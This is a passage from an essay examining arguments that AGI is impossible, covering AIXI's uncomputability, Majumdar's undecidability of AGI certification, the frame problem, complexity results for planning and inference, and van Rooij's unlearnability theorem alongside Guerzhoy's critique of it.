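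The same trap can be built for any computable agent, using a computable environment that gives the agent no reward but would have given it a large one for a different choice. No computer program is therefore optimal in every computable environment.

### How close a computer can get

Some uncomputable functions are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. An example is the program in the discussion of Gödel's theorem that outputs "this never halts" and changes its answer if the computation halts. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent ought to be at least limit computable, or it would be "useless to guide practical research".

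Hutter's original AIXI, which has an endless future, fails this test on at least some universal machines. Leike and Hutter trace the failure to two causes. First, AIXI can choose either of two equally good actions, but establishing that they are exactly equal is harder than finding the better of two unequal ones. Second, some environments in the mixture may stop producing percepts, and the original definition counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. AIXI therefore prefers a tiny reward in a world that continues to a large one in a world that then ends.

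Leike and Hutter remedy both problems by accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best and redefining value so that every reward counts. The resulting agent is limit computable but still not computable, and on some universal machines even the ε-optimal version would solve the halting problem. If the agent knows its environment's probabilities and the environment is certain to continue, ε-optimal behaviour is computable, so the obstacle is uncertainty over every computable environment at once.

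Hutter also defined a computable version of the agent, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. In each cycle it runs all of them, about 2^l programs. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate, counting only programs with a formal proof that they never overestimate. Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as any other agent within the same limits, in a sense that relies on these provable estimates. Its computing time per cycle is of the order of t · 2^l.

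For programs of 1,000 bits, equivalent to only 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10³⁰¹. A computer that ran 10¹⁸ programs a second would need more than 10²⁶⁵ times the present age of the universe to choose one action, and each additional bit of program length would double that time.

AIXItl is nevertheless an ordinary algorithm, so its problem is the amount of computation it needs. The 2^l figure applies to exhaustive search and is not a lower bound on the computation needed to find a good agent by other means. Leike and Hutter mention that AIXI has already inspired practical programs, including a 2011 approximation by Joel Veness and colleagues that samples possible futures instead of examining all of them.

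### From an uncomputable ideal to an impossible machine

Υ gives every agent a score, so the fact that the highest-scoring agent is uncomputable does not by itself show that no computer can have general intelligence. A sceptic who defines general intelligence as success across all computable environments and draws that conclusion must also assume that only the best agent counts as generally intelligent.

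Uncomputability also doesn't prevent computable agents from scoring as close to the maximum as anyone likes. Rewards in E are never negative and never total more than 1, so for any margin, however small, AIXI earns all but that much of its expected reward within some finite number of steps. Only finitely many histories can occur in that time, so a finite table, which is computable, could list AIXI's action for each of them. An agent that followed the table would score within the chosen margin of AIXI. The argument rests on Leike and Hutter's observation that the optimal policy for a fixed lifetime fits into a finite number of bits. Like the table of replies that would pass Turing's test, this one would be far too large to build.

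People are not AIXI either. They fail in most of the environments that the measure includes, and anyone who could predict a person's choices could build the trap from the proof around that person. So the theorem limits optimality over all computable environments, which people don't have, but it doesn't limit human-level performance. Legg and Hutter think that if someone proved an upper limit on the score of feasible machines and then found that people exceed it, this would prove that something in people is uncomputable. That conclusion is too strong, because an agent can be computable without being feasible to build. Nobody has found such a limit.

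The sceptic's best reply to this defence is that if no machine can reach the ideal, and nobody can compute how far below it a given machine falls, then "general" has no clear meaning for any machine that someone might build. Legg and Hutter answer by separating a definition from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind. No one can check a sequence for every pattern, but the definition is still useful, and statisticians test for the patterns they can check. Legg and Veness (2011) similarly propose a practical approximation to Υ in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

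That resolves the complaint about measurement, but it doesn't settle how high a score must be to count as AGI. The sceptic is right about this, and anyone asking whether AGI is possible, including sceptics, needs a different definition.

### AGI relative to tasks and a budget

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines an agent as an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution μ over those tasks, a measure of performance, and a budget B for computation, memory, time and other resources. Legg and Hutter had rejected such budgets. They thought a definition doesn't need to limit resources if reality already does, and shouldn't if reality doesn't, because a machine that solves everything would be intelligent however many resources it used.

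Majumdar's AGI must satisfy nine axioms, including transfer between tasks, robustness and calibrated confidence. The first, breadth, requires that

P(performance on τ ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn at random from μ

If θ is 0.8 and δ is 0.05, for example, the agent must score at least 0.8 on at least 95% of tasks. An agent can therefore be an AGI relative to one distribution and not another. Majumdar concludes that predictions of AGI by a certain date have no formal meaning unless they specify a distribution. This requirement is fair and easy to meet. A forecaster could specify "nine in ten of the tasks that office workers do, at no more than their wages", which is rough but clear enough to settle a bet.

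Several of the stronger claims have faulty proofs. Majumdar writes that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can make an agent lose its AGI status. But the proof mixes in a task that the agent fails, with a weight that must be larger than δ, so the change is not arbitrarily small. For example, an agent that fails on 1% of tasks when the axiom allows 5% still passes after any shift of less than four percentage points. The proof that universal robustness is impossible has a similar fault. Its last inequality holds only if the axiom allows no failures, but the axiom allows the agent to fail on a fraction of tasks.

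Another theorem is meant to show that no finite set of tests can settle whether an agent qualifies, whatever the task distribution. The proof compares a distribution without a certain bad task to one that includes it with probability ε, and an evaluator supposedly can do no better than guess. But if ε is 10%, the probability that 100 tests include the bad task at least once is more than 99.99%. In borderline cases, though, no fixed number of tests can reliably distinguish agents that fail slightly less often than δ allows from those that fail slightly more often.

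### Rice's theorem and the budget

The paper's main claim, that no algorithm can certify AGI, relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose a program that runs forever without output lacks the property, and let G be a program that has it. For any program P, we can write a program Q that first runs P and then, if P halts, behaves exactly like G. Q has the property if and only if P halts, so an algorithm that could decide the property for every Q would also decide the halting problem. If the endless program has the property instead, the same argument works with a G that lacks it.

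Majumdar reasons that being an AGI depends only on behaviour, and that some agents qualify while others do not, so Rice's theorem applies. But Rice's theorem covers all programs, while Majumdar's agents must keep within the budget B. The program Q might run P for a trillion years before doing anything, which would exceed any budget. If every agent must finish each task within a fixed number of steps, an examiner can run it for that many steps and observe the result. With finitely many tasks that also end in bounded time, the examiner can compute exactly how often the agent succeeds. If there are infinitely many tasks and their distribution is computable, testing a finite number of the most likely ones gives the success rate to any desired accuracy. That is enough to decide whether the agent is broad enough, unless its success rate is exactly at the threshold. Certification could still take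 impractically long, which would make it intractable rather than undecidable.

Majumdar also argues, in the style of Gödel and Tarski, that no sound formal theory contains a formula it can prove of exactly those agents that are AGIs. The proof relies on a search for a derivation that an agent qualifies or that it does not, and assumes the search will find one. But the hypotheses don't guarantee a derivation when the agent does not qualify. Halting is a counterexample to this style of argument. Ordinary arithmetic, if sound, proves "this program halts" of exactly the programs that halt, because a completed run serves as a proof, yet halting is undecidable.

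Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, is more careful about the finite case. He accepts that an algorithm can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the check is intractable in the worst case. But he argues that an AGI would rewrite itself, and that no algorithm can tell for every such system whether it will remain safe after its next change. A developer could allow only changes proven safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a loss of generality because he defines AGI to include open-ended self-modification. A system without it might still perform every cognitive task that people can.

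### Certifying a property and having it

Even a valid proof that certifying AGI is undecidable would, like the halting theorem, rule out only an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts every list correctly. Programmers still write correct sorting programs, and they can prove particular ones correct because they designed them to be easy to reason about. A program can also have a property that nobody ever proves it has.

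Majumdar also argues that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successors, is ill-posed if it depends on the system certifying that it or its successor is an AGI. His corollary, however, rules out only a procedure that is right about all agents. A self-improving system needs to judge only the successor it has just designed, and it can choose designs that it is able to check. It could also rely on test results, as human engineers do, and accept some risk of error. That risk matters a great deal to anyone who wants a guarantee before switching the system on, but it does not prevent the system from being capable.

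Majumdar does not claim that AGI cannot be built, and his theorem could not support that claim. Rice's theorem applies only to properties that some programs have, so he has to assume in his proof that at least one agent within the budget is an AGI.

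## Hard reasoning problems that people nevertheless manage

The arguments from Gödel's theorem and AIXI rely on uncomputable tasks. Intractability arguments start from more ordinary ones, such as keeping track of what has changed in a room, planning a trip or working out why the grass is wet. A machine that matched people across the range of cognitive tasks would have to handle ones like these.

### The frame problem

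John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, when AI researchers were trying to write down a robot's knowledge as sentences of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object a certain colour gives it that colour, and moving it to a certain place puts it there. Suppose a robot paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden, but the rules imply only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

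The obvious remedy is to add rules, called frame axioms, that state what each action doesn't change. Most actions change few properties, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N extra rules. A robot that has 100 actions and tracks 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000.

A single rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary would replace the whole list. Classical logic can't express this rule, because the rule has an open-ended set of exceptions, such as moving the object into a pot of paint, and in classical logic adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which a new premise can remove a conclusion, but simple stories caused trouble for these too. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a man. A logic that only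 keeps changes to a minimum allows the gun to become unloaded during the wait, so that the man survives, because this story breaks the rule once, as does the story in which he dies. Later systems handle such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

### Fodor on relevance

Philosophers, beginning with Daniel Dennett in 1978, took the frame problem to be a larger problem about how a reasoner can tell which of its beliefs to revise after an action. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea. It has to update its belief about where the cup is, and it can leave its beliefs about the room temperature alone. But if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. Many AI programs update only what an action directly changes and leave everything else as it was, a policy that McDermott called the "sleeping dog"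 strategy. A robot following it might not consider the spoon. Jerry Fodor asked how the robot could ever know that it had revised everything that needed revising, and compared this to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

To consider only what is relevant, the robot would have to recognise the context, because relevance depends on it. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognising the context would need a wider context of their own, and so on without end. Fodor added that nothing can be excluded in advance, because any belief might turn out to bear on any other. His clearest example was analogy, which connects subjects that nobody had thought were related. He concluded that this is a fundamental barrier to explaining in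 computational terms how people form beliefs.

Checking a million beliefs one at a time takes a million checks, which a fast computer can do in well under a second, so consulting everything one believes is not intractable in the technical sense. The number of possibilities becomes unmanageable when beliefs matter in combination, since 300 beliefs have about 10⁹⁰ subsets. Deciding whether a set of beliefs is logically consistent is NP-hard. Fodor's argument therefore needs the further premise that good thinking requires searching through such combinations. People show little sign of doing that, and they often fail to notice contradictions in what they believe.

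McDermott similarly argued that people overlook consequences they had all the information to foresee, as beginners at chess do, so a robot that sometimes does the same is no worse off than they are. Fodor replied that this doesn't explain how people decide what to ignore. He is right, but the lack of an explanation isn't evidence that no machine could do it. Someone who claims that needs to show that people decide what to ignore in a way no program could.

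Fodor also questioned the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe. A logic can state this in one line, so it isn't a technical difficulty, but it shows that "most things don't change" is true only for a suitable choice of properties. A robot needs a good vocabulary of properties before it can use the rule, and that vocabulary is a kind of inductive bias.

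Some philosophers doubt that all these puzzles belong together. *Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) describes the philosophers' objections as "merely superficially related". Chow (2013) distinguishes six versions of the frame problem. None of the versions described here comes with a proof that a precisely stated task is hard. Such proofs are found in work on formal models of planning and inference.

### Planning

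In 1994, Tom Bylander analysed the complexity of planning problems written in a format called STRIPS. The input lists the facts that hold at the start, the goals, and the possible actions, including which facts must be true or false before each action and which facts it makes true or false. The problem is to decide whether any sequence of actions achieves the goals. Bylander proved that this is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That class includes all of NP, so planning is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and probably harder.

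One reason is that a short description can require a very long plan. For example, a puzzle might start with a row of 100 switches, all off, and the goal of turning them all on. A switch can be turned on only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off. The switches behave like the digits of a binary counter, so turning them all on takes 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 steps, or about 10³⁰. Nobody could carry out that plan or even write it down step by step.

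### Exact and approximate inference

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. It might contain the variables "rain", "sprinkler on" and "grass wet", with a table giving the probability of wet grass for each combination of the other two. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that it is NP-hard to calculate the probability that a given variable in such a network is true, or even to decide whether that probability is greater than zero.

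The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables makes a logical formula true. Give the network a fair coin flip for each of the formula's n variables, and add further variables that work out step by step whether the formula is true under those flips. If s of the 2ⁿ possible assignments satisfy the formula, the last variable Y has probability

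P(Y = true) = s / 2ⁿ

This probability is greater than zero exactly when the formula has a solution, so anyone who could always tell whether such a probability is zero could solve 3-SAT.

An estimate would often be enough in practice, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that estimating can be just as hard as exact calculation. In their version of the problem, the input also includes evidence, meaning the observed values of certain variables, and the task is to estimate the probability of another variable given that evidence. Always answering 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, but they proved that guaranteeing any smaller fixed error is NP-hard.

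To see why, we can take the same network, with the formula's truth as evidence, and estimate the probability that its first variable is true. Suppose the error is always less than 0.5. If the estimate is above 0.5, the real probability is above zero, so some solution makes the variable true. If the estimate is 0.5 or lower, the real probability is below one, so some solution makes it false. We fix the variable accordingly, add its value to the evidence, and go on to the next. After n questions every variable has a value, and we can easily check whether the assignment satisfies the formula. It will if the formula has a solution.

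Without the evidence, one can easily estimate the probability that the variable is true by simulating the network 10,000 times and counting how often it comes out true. The estimate will usually be accurate to within about one percentage point. With evidence, only the runs that match it count. If the evidence has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a matching run turns up about once in 10³⁰ attempts. People seldom have to explain anything that improbable given everything else they know, but the theorem includes such cases.

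### From a hard task to an impossible machine

The sceptic can now put the argument like this:

1. General intelligence requires the ability to do task T, such as planning or inferring causes.
2. T is NP-hard.
3. If P differs from NP, no algorithm does T in polynomial time on every input.
4. So no machine that anyone could afford to run has general intelligence.

The argument is flawed because T changes meaning between the premises. In the first, planning is what people do when they organise a holiday. In the second, it is a mathematical problem that covers every set of actions anyone could write down, including the 100 switches, and people can't solve that problem either.

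The theorems aren't specific to electronic computers. If the brain is a physical system that computes, and a task is hard for every computer, then it is hard for the brain. Since people plan and infer causes, either the formal model demands more than people achieve, or people face only inputs that are easier than the worst cases. The sceptic could also say that brains don't compute, but that argument would rest on something like Penrose's unknown physics rather than on the complexity theorems.

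Hardness in the worst case doesn't establish how hard typical cases are, as the travelling salesman problem shows. Guerzhoy adds that cognitive science is not yet developed enough to supply the premises for a proof. Proving that the planning people do is hard would require an exact description of it, which nobody has.

### The tractable cognition thesis

Cognitive scientists have long known about these theorems, and many of them draw a conclusion about their models instead of about machines. Iris van Rooij gave this approach its fullest statement in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), which holds that computational tractability constrains human cognitive capacities because minds and brains are finite systems with limited resources. If a psychologist proposes that people compute a function that turns out to be intractable, the proposal is wrong as it stands.

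In her doctoral thesis, *Tractable Cognition*, van Rooij (2003) describes how psychologists had reacted to hardness results. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater rejected logic-based models of everyday reasoning altogether because checking beliefs for consistency is NP-hard. John Tsotsos found that a general form of visual search is NP-complete and revised his model so that knowing the target narrows the search. Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt kept an intractable model of how people make their beliefs cohere and assumed that the mind approximates it. Van Rooij favours revision because, she argues, one hardness result can't discredit a whole framework. She notes that the Bayesian approach, which Oaksford and Chater preferred to logic, has intractability problems of its own.

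The simplest version of the thesis equates "tractable" with "solvable in polynomial time". Van Rooij thinks this is too strict, because an NP-hard problem may be difficult only when a particular feature of the input is large.

### Fixed-parameter tractability

A host has a list of 100 possible guests, some of whom can't stand each other, and wants to know whether she can leave out at most k people so that no quarrelling pair remains. Computer scientists call this problem vertex cover, and it is NP-hard. Trying every guest list would mean considering 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Instead, she can pick any quarrelling pair still on the list. One of the two has to go, so she tries removing the first person and, separately, the second. In each case, she picks another quarrelling pair and repeats, giving up after k removals. This leads to at most 2ᵏ sequences of choices.

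Van Rooij compares the running times for a computer that takes 10,000 steps a second. With n = 100, an algorithm that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes 4 × 10¹⁸ years. One that needs 2ᵏ × n steps, with k = 10, takes

2¹⁰ × 100 = 102,400 steps, or about 10 seconds.

With k = 20 it takes just under three hours. The time still grows exponentially with the number of people to leave out, but not with the length of the list.

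In general, a problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves every instance of it in at most

f(k) · nᶜ steps,

where n is the size of the input, c is a constant and f can be any function of k alone, including an exponential one. Van Rooij's version of the thesis is that the functions people compute are fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice.

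A small parameter doesn't always help. Suppose the host wants to choose k people so that everyone else on the list knows at least one of them. This problem, called dominating set, looks like the other one, but most experts think it is not fixed-parameter tractable for k. Checking every group of ten people out of 100 takes on the order of 100¹⁰ steps, which is about 320 million years at the same speed. So a psychologist who says "people only deal with small cases" still has to prove that the problem is easy when that particular parameter is small.

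The thesis can also yield predictions. *Why is a raven like a writing desk*, a dissertation on analogical reasoning, reports that van Rooij and others proved that the computations in a leading theory of analogy are tractable when the analogy matches only a few objects. People should therefore find good analogies quickly when few objects are involved and do worse as the number grows. This result addresses only part of Fodor's worry about analogy, because it assumes that the two things to compare have already come to mind.

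The evidence from psychology is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews several abilities for which the polynomial-time version of the thesis fails and the fixed-parameter version fits. It also describes a case of social reasoning in which the problems people find harder are not the ones with greater computational complexity. This case suggests that complexity classes are a poor guide to everyday difficulty. It doesn't refute the thesis, because a limit on what brains can compute needn't predict which of two feasible tasks feels harder.

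### Why approximation is not enough

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation alone doesn't guarantee tractability. They are replying to an objection many cognitive scientists would make, that the hardness of exact inference doesn't matter because people don't need exact answers. Their example is finding the most probable explanation. The input is a set of hypotheses, a set of observations and a network of the probabilities that connect them. The output is the combination of true and false hypotheses that is most probable given the observations.

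Finding this combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable. Even finding a combination with a probability of at least q is NP-hard, for any q between 0 and 1.

*Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2012) extends the point to heuristics, or rules of thumb. Suppose a fast program gave the wrong answer to an NP-hard problem on only finitely many inputs. Adding a table of the right answers for those inputs would produce a fast program that is always correct, which is impossible if P differs from NP. Every fast heuristic for such a problem therefore fails on infinitely many inputs. Those inputs could still be extremely rare, so the proof doesn't rule out a heuristic that works almost all the time.

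They have a similar proof about answers that are nearly right. Suppose the correct answer is a list of 100 trues and falses, and a fast program never gets more than two of them wrong. Only 5,051 lists differ from the program's answer in at most two places, and one of those is correct. If correct answers are easy to recognise, checking all 5,051 solves the problem exactly. So for many NP-hard problems, getting within a fixed number of errors is as hard as getting everything right. The proof doesn't apply if the permitted number of errors grows with the length of the list, as it does when the target is 95% accuracy.

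Van Rooij and colleagues also warn against assuming that "good enough" is easy. One of their examples is a version of the satisfiability problem in which the yes-or-no answer only has to be right with a probability above one half. They say this is still intractable on standard assumptions, but that is wrong if "above one half" is taken literally. A program can try one random assignment, answer "yes" if it works, and otherwise answer "no" slightly more often than "yes". With the right bias, the program is right more than half the time on every input, though by an extremely small margin. The claim is correct if the program has to be right at least, say, 51% of the time on every input, because running it many times and taking the majority answer would then almost always give the right answer.

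Their other example asks for an assignment that satisfies some target number of a formula's clauses, where a clause is a list of alternatives such as "a or not b or c". The difficulty depends on the target. If each clause has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies 87.5% of the clauses on average, and a fast program can always match this. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing 88% is NP-hard, even when all the clauses can be satisfied together. A sceptic who relies on the hardness of approximation has to show that human performance exceeds a threshold like this one, and nobody has done so for planning or everyday inference.

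Explaining people also differs from building machines. Van Rooij and colleagues object to heuristics as explanations because a psychologist who says that people compute f, and also that they use a heuristic that sometimes disagrees with f, makes two incompatible predictions. The psychologist should say that people compute whatever the heuristic computes. An engineer who wants a machine to perform as well as people can accept that revision, because the machine doesn't need to compute f either.

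### Restrictions that do remove the hardness

Restricting the structure of the network does make inference tractable, as Kwisthout and colleagues explain. Suppose that 100 yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each depends directly only on the one before. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible explanations, but one can work along the chain and keep only two partial explanations at each variable, the best that ends in "yes" and the best that ends in "no". Extending these by one variable gives four candidates, and one again keeps the best for each ending. This finds the most probable explanation exactly, in about 400 comparisons.

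The same method works for networks of low treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a simple branching tree. For yes-or-no variables, the time needed grows roughly as n · 2ʷ, where w is the treewidth, so finding the most probable explanation is fixed-parameter tractable for w. This result requires every variable in the network to be either a hypothesis or an observation. Kwisthout and colleagues also allow intermediate variables that are neither, and then low treewidth alone is not enough.

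Other hard problems become easy in similar ways. Satisfiability is solvable in polynomial time if no clause has more than two variables, because each choice then forces others. For example, if "a or b" must hold and a is false, b has to be true. Deciding whether a plan exists is easy if no action makes a true fact false or requires a fact to be false. One can perform every available action until nothing new becomes true, then check whether the goals hold.

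These results explain why programs that estimate probabilities often work well even though the general problem is NP-hard. According to Kwisthout and colleagues, such programs are fast and accurate only on the inputs for which the problem is tractable. Kwisthout (2015) adds that, for a closely related inference problem, it is unclear whether the conditions that make approximation tractable ever differ from those that make exact computation tractable.

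People may rely on restrictions of this kind. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) describes van Rooij's view that people don't solve the full NP-hard problem, but adds that they have to identify a tractable part of it to work within. For most human abilities, nobody knows what that part is. A sceptic can fairly say that a builder of AGI would have to find that part, or find a machine that can identify it.

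The usual explanation is that people acquired the right restrictions through evolution. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines three theories that explain the mind's efficiency this way, including one that says evolution gave people a toolbox of simple heuristics. In each case, the explanation only moves the difficulty from the mind to evolution, because producing a suitable set of tools is itself an intractable problem in the formal model. But the same reply applies to this result as to the others, since evolution did produce human minds. Van Rooij and other colleagues later made a similar argument about machine learning, claiming to prove that no feasible method could learn human-like behaviour from data.

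## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Many AI companies hope to reach AGI through machine learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that this is intractable. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they don't deny that a program with human-like behaviour exists, but they claim that no method can find one from examples of human behaviour in a feasible amount of time. They conclude that AGI is not inevitable, and that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

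Guerzhoy treats this as the model unlearnability argument. Van Rooij and her co-authors state their claim mathematically and offer a proof that others can check, whereas most sceptics make such claims only informally.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

The authors imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw examples from a probability distribution D. Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors and no sampling bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including those not yet invented. The task, which the authors call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program that responds to situations roughly as people would.

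To make this precise, they write situations as strings of n bits and behaviours as strings of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. Choosing a behaviour at random would therefore succeed with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia has limited memory, so the program can be at most K bits long. A method solves AI-by-Learning if, with non-negligible probability, it finds a program A within this limit for which

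P(A(s) ∈ B_s) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), for a situation s drawn at random from D

The margin ε(n) must also be non-negligible, which means that for large n it is at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. A margin of 1/n² qualifies, but 1/2ⁿ does not. For situations of 1,000 bits, 1/n² is one in a million, so a method could qualify even if it succeeded only once in a million attempts and the program it then produced beat chance by only one in a million.

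This standard is deliberately far weaker than AGI in the usual sense, because if even this is intractable, so is anything stricter. The proof also allows for the assumption that every candidate program runs in polynomial time. The difficulty then lies entirely in finding the program, and the result would hold even if all human thought were tractable, as van Rooij's tractable cognition thesis claims.

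### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof is a reduction from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection to human behaviour. The input is a number k and a source of examples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It comes with a promise that one of these cases holds:

1. Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x correctly every time.
2. Every program of size at most k predicts y correctly with probability at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

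Here δ is any constant between 0 and 1. The problem is to decide which case holds.

If δ is 1/2 and n is 10,000, the second case allows a program to beat a coin flip by only 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. So either some short program is perfect or every short program is practically no better than guessing. These cases can still be hard to tell apart, because if y is one bit of an encrypted version of x, it looks like a coin flip to anyone without the key.

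The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that learning programs is NP-hard, and van Rooij and colleagues take the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance from his proof. Because their own argument uses randomised algorithms, they need a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm, even one that may flip coins and occasionally make a mistake. Most computer scientists believe this too.

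### The reduction step by step

Suppose that someone has a fast method M that solves AI-by-Learning. They could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and its y as the appropriate behaviour, set K equal to k, and let M learn from the source.
2. Test the program that M returns on fresh examples, and record how often it is right.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
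4. If that program does clearly better than chance, answer "case 1". Otherwise answer "case 2".

In case 1, a perfect program exists within the size limit, so M will sometimes find a program that beats chance by a non-negligible margin. In case 2, there is no such program, and with enough test examples a bad program is very unlikely to score well by luck.

For example, suppose that n is 100, that M succeeds in one run out of a hundred, and that its successful programs are right 51% of the time. The probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. Testing a program on a million fresh examples measures its accuracy with a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points, easily small enough to distinguish 51% from 50.1%, the most that case 2 allows if δ is 1/2. The procedure needs 1,000 runs of M and a billion tests, and these numbers grow only polynomially with n.

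A fast M would therefore make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, M cannot exist. The authors call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

The size limit matters more than the informal summary suggests. According to that summary, no program works better than chance in case 2, but the promise covers only programs of size at most k. A longer program might predict y perfectly. If M could return longer programs, a good test score would no longer show that case 1 holds, and the reduction would fail. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a method that finds good programs much longer than the shortest one, and such a method would be good enough for most engineers. A sceptic could close this gap by assuming that secure ciphers exist, because no fast learner can predict a secure cipher, however long a program it writes, but that assumption is stronger than the one used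 in the proof.

The theorem also concerns computing time, not the amount of data. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up would take an astronomical amount of resources, "such as time and number of samples", and Guerzhoy reads their paper as implicitly claiming that language models need exponentially many examples. But in case 1, a learner with unlimited computing time would need far fewer. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, and a program that is wrong 10% of the time gets m random examples all right with probability only 0.9ᵐ. If k is a million, seven million examples would almost certainly eliminate every program that bad. Searching through some 2^1,000,000 candidates for one that survives would still take too long.

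### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

The informal description of AI-by-Learning takes D to be a distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction M learns from whatever source Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2026), published in the same journal as the original paper, identifies this switch as the central flaw. A method that learns human behaviour well might still fail on the source in the reduction. It would then not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence wouldn't contradict Hirahara's theorem.

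The proof does work if M has to succeed on every distribution that a fast program can generate. Guerzhoy notes that the appendix to the original paper requires this, since M must learn "regardless of the distribution". But on that definition, AI-by-Learning is the general problem of learning any tractable function from examples. Computer scientists have known since the early days of computational learning theory that some tractable functions are unlearnable, but this doesn't imply that human behaviour is one of them. Guerzhoy compares the inference to declaring a particular satisfiability problem intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete, without checking whether that problem is an easy one.

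Van Rooij and her co-authors restrict D to sources that a fast program can generate, on the grounds that if cognition is computation, a program can generate examples of human behaviour. This excludes very little, although according to Guerzhoy they treat it as a significant restriction. A fast program could respond to every situation with an ungrammatical string that no person would produce, or with a cryptographic hash of the situation, which is a scrambled summary that nobody can feasibly reverse. Human behaviour has far more structure. A record of human chess moves, for instance, has to reflect the rules of chess.

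The authors also say that their result is a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have noisy and biased data and so face a harder problem than Ingenia. That would follow if the authors had only made the problem easier. But they also made it harder by requiring success on every source, and they haven't shown that learning from an arbitrary source is never harder than learning from people.

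The low standard for success causes another problem if D is supposed to be human behaviour. If D is human conversation, with replies written as strings of bits, almost all such strings are gibberish. A random string is therefore hardly ever a plausible reply, and chance level is close to zero. A program that always answers "Sorry, I don't know" gives a reply that a person might give in many situations, so it beats chance by a wide margin and meets the formal requirement. If the theorem applied to human conversation, no fast method could find such a program, but anyone can write it in one line.

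### ImageNet and image brightness

Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to a task that machines have already learned, which is classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection labelled by what each photograph shows. The proof uses no facts about people, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout and conclude that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. But Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do it in 2012.

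A defender of the theorem could reply that ImageNet is a single collection of images, while intractability concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the input. Guerzhoy grants that the ImageNet task might in theory be intractable and have been achieved anyway. His second example, which avoids this problem, is learning to separate images with an average brightness below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones. A learner can do this for images of any size by computing the average brightness of each training image and looking for the cut-off. Yet the same substitution would "prove" that this task is intractable too.

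Van Rooij and colleagues argue that AI systems seem human-like only in lenient tests. They cite more rigorous studies in which the likeness breaks down, including work on neural networks for vision and speech. These studies are good evidence about whether those networks see and hear as people do, but they don't support the theorem. The theorem concerns programs that barely beat chance, and a network can easily beat chance while making some mistakes very unlike human ones.

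The authors also predict that, however much AI improves, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". This could be true even of an excellent program, because 100 bits can describe about 10³⁰ situations, and a program that errs in one in a million of them is wrong in about 10²⁴.

### No free lunch on three bits

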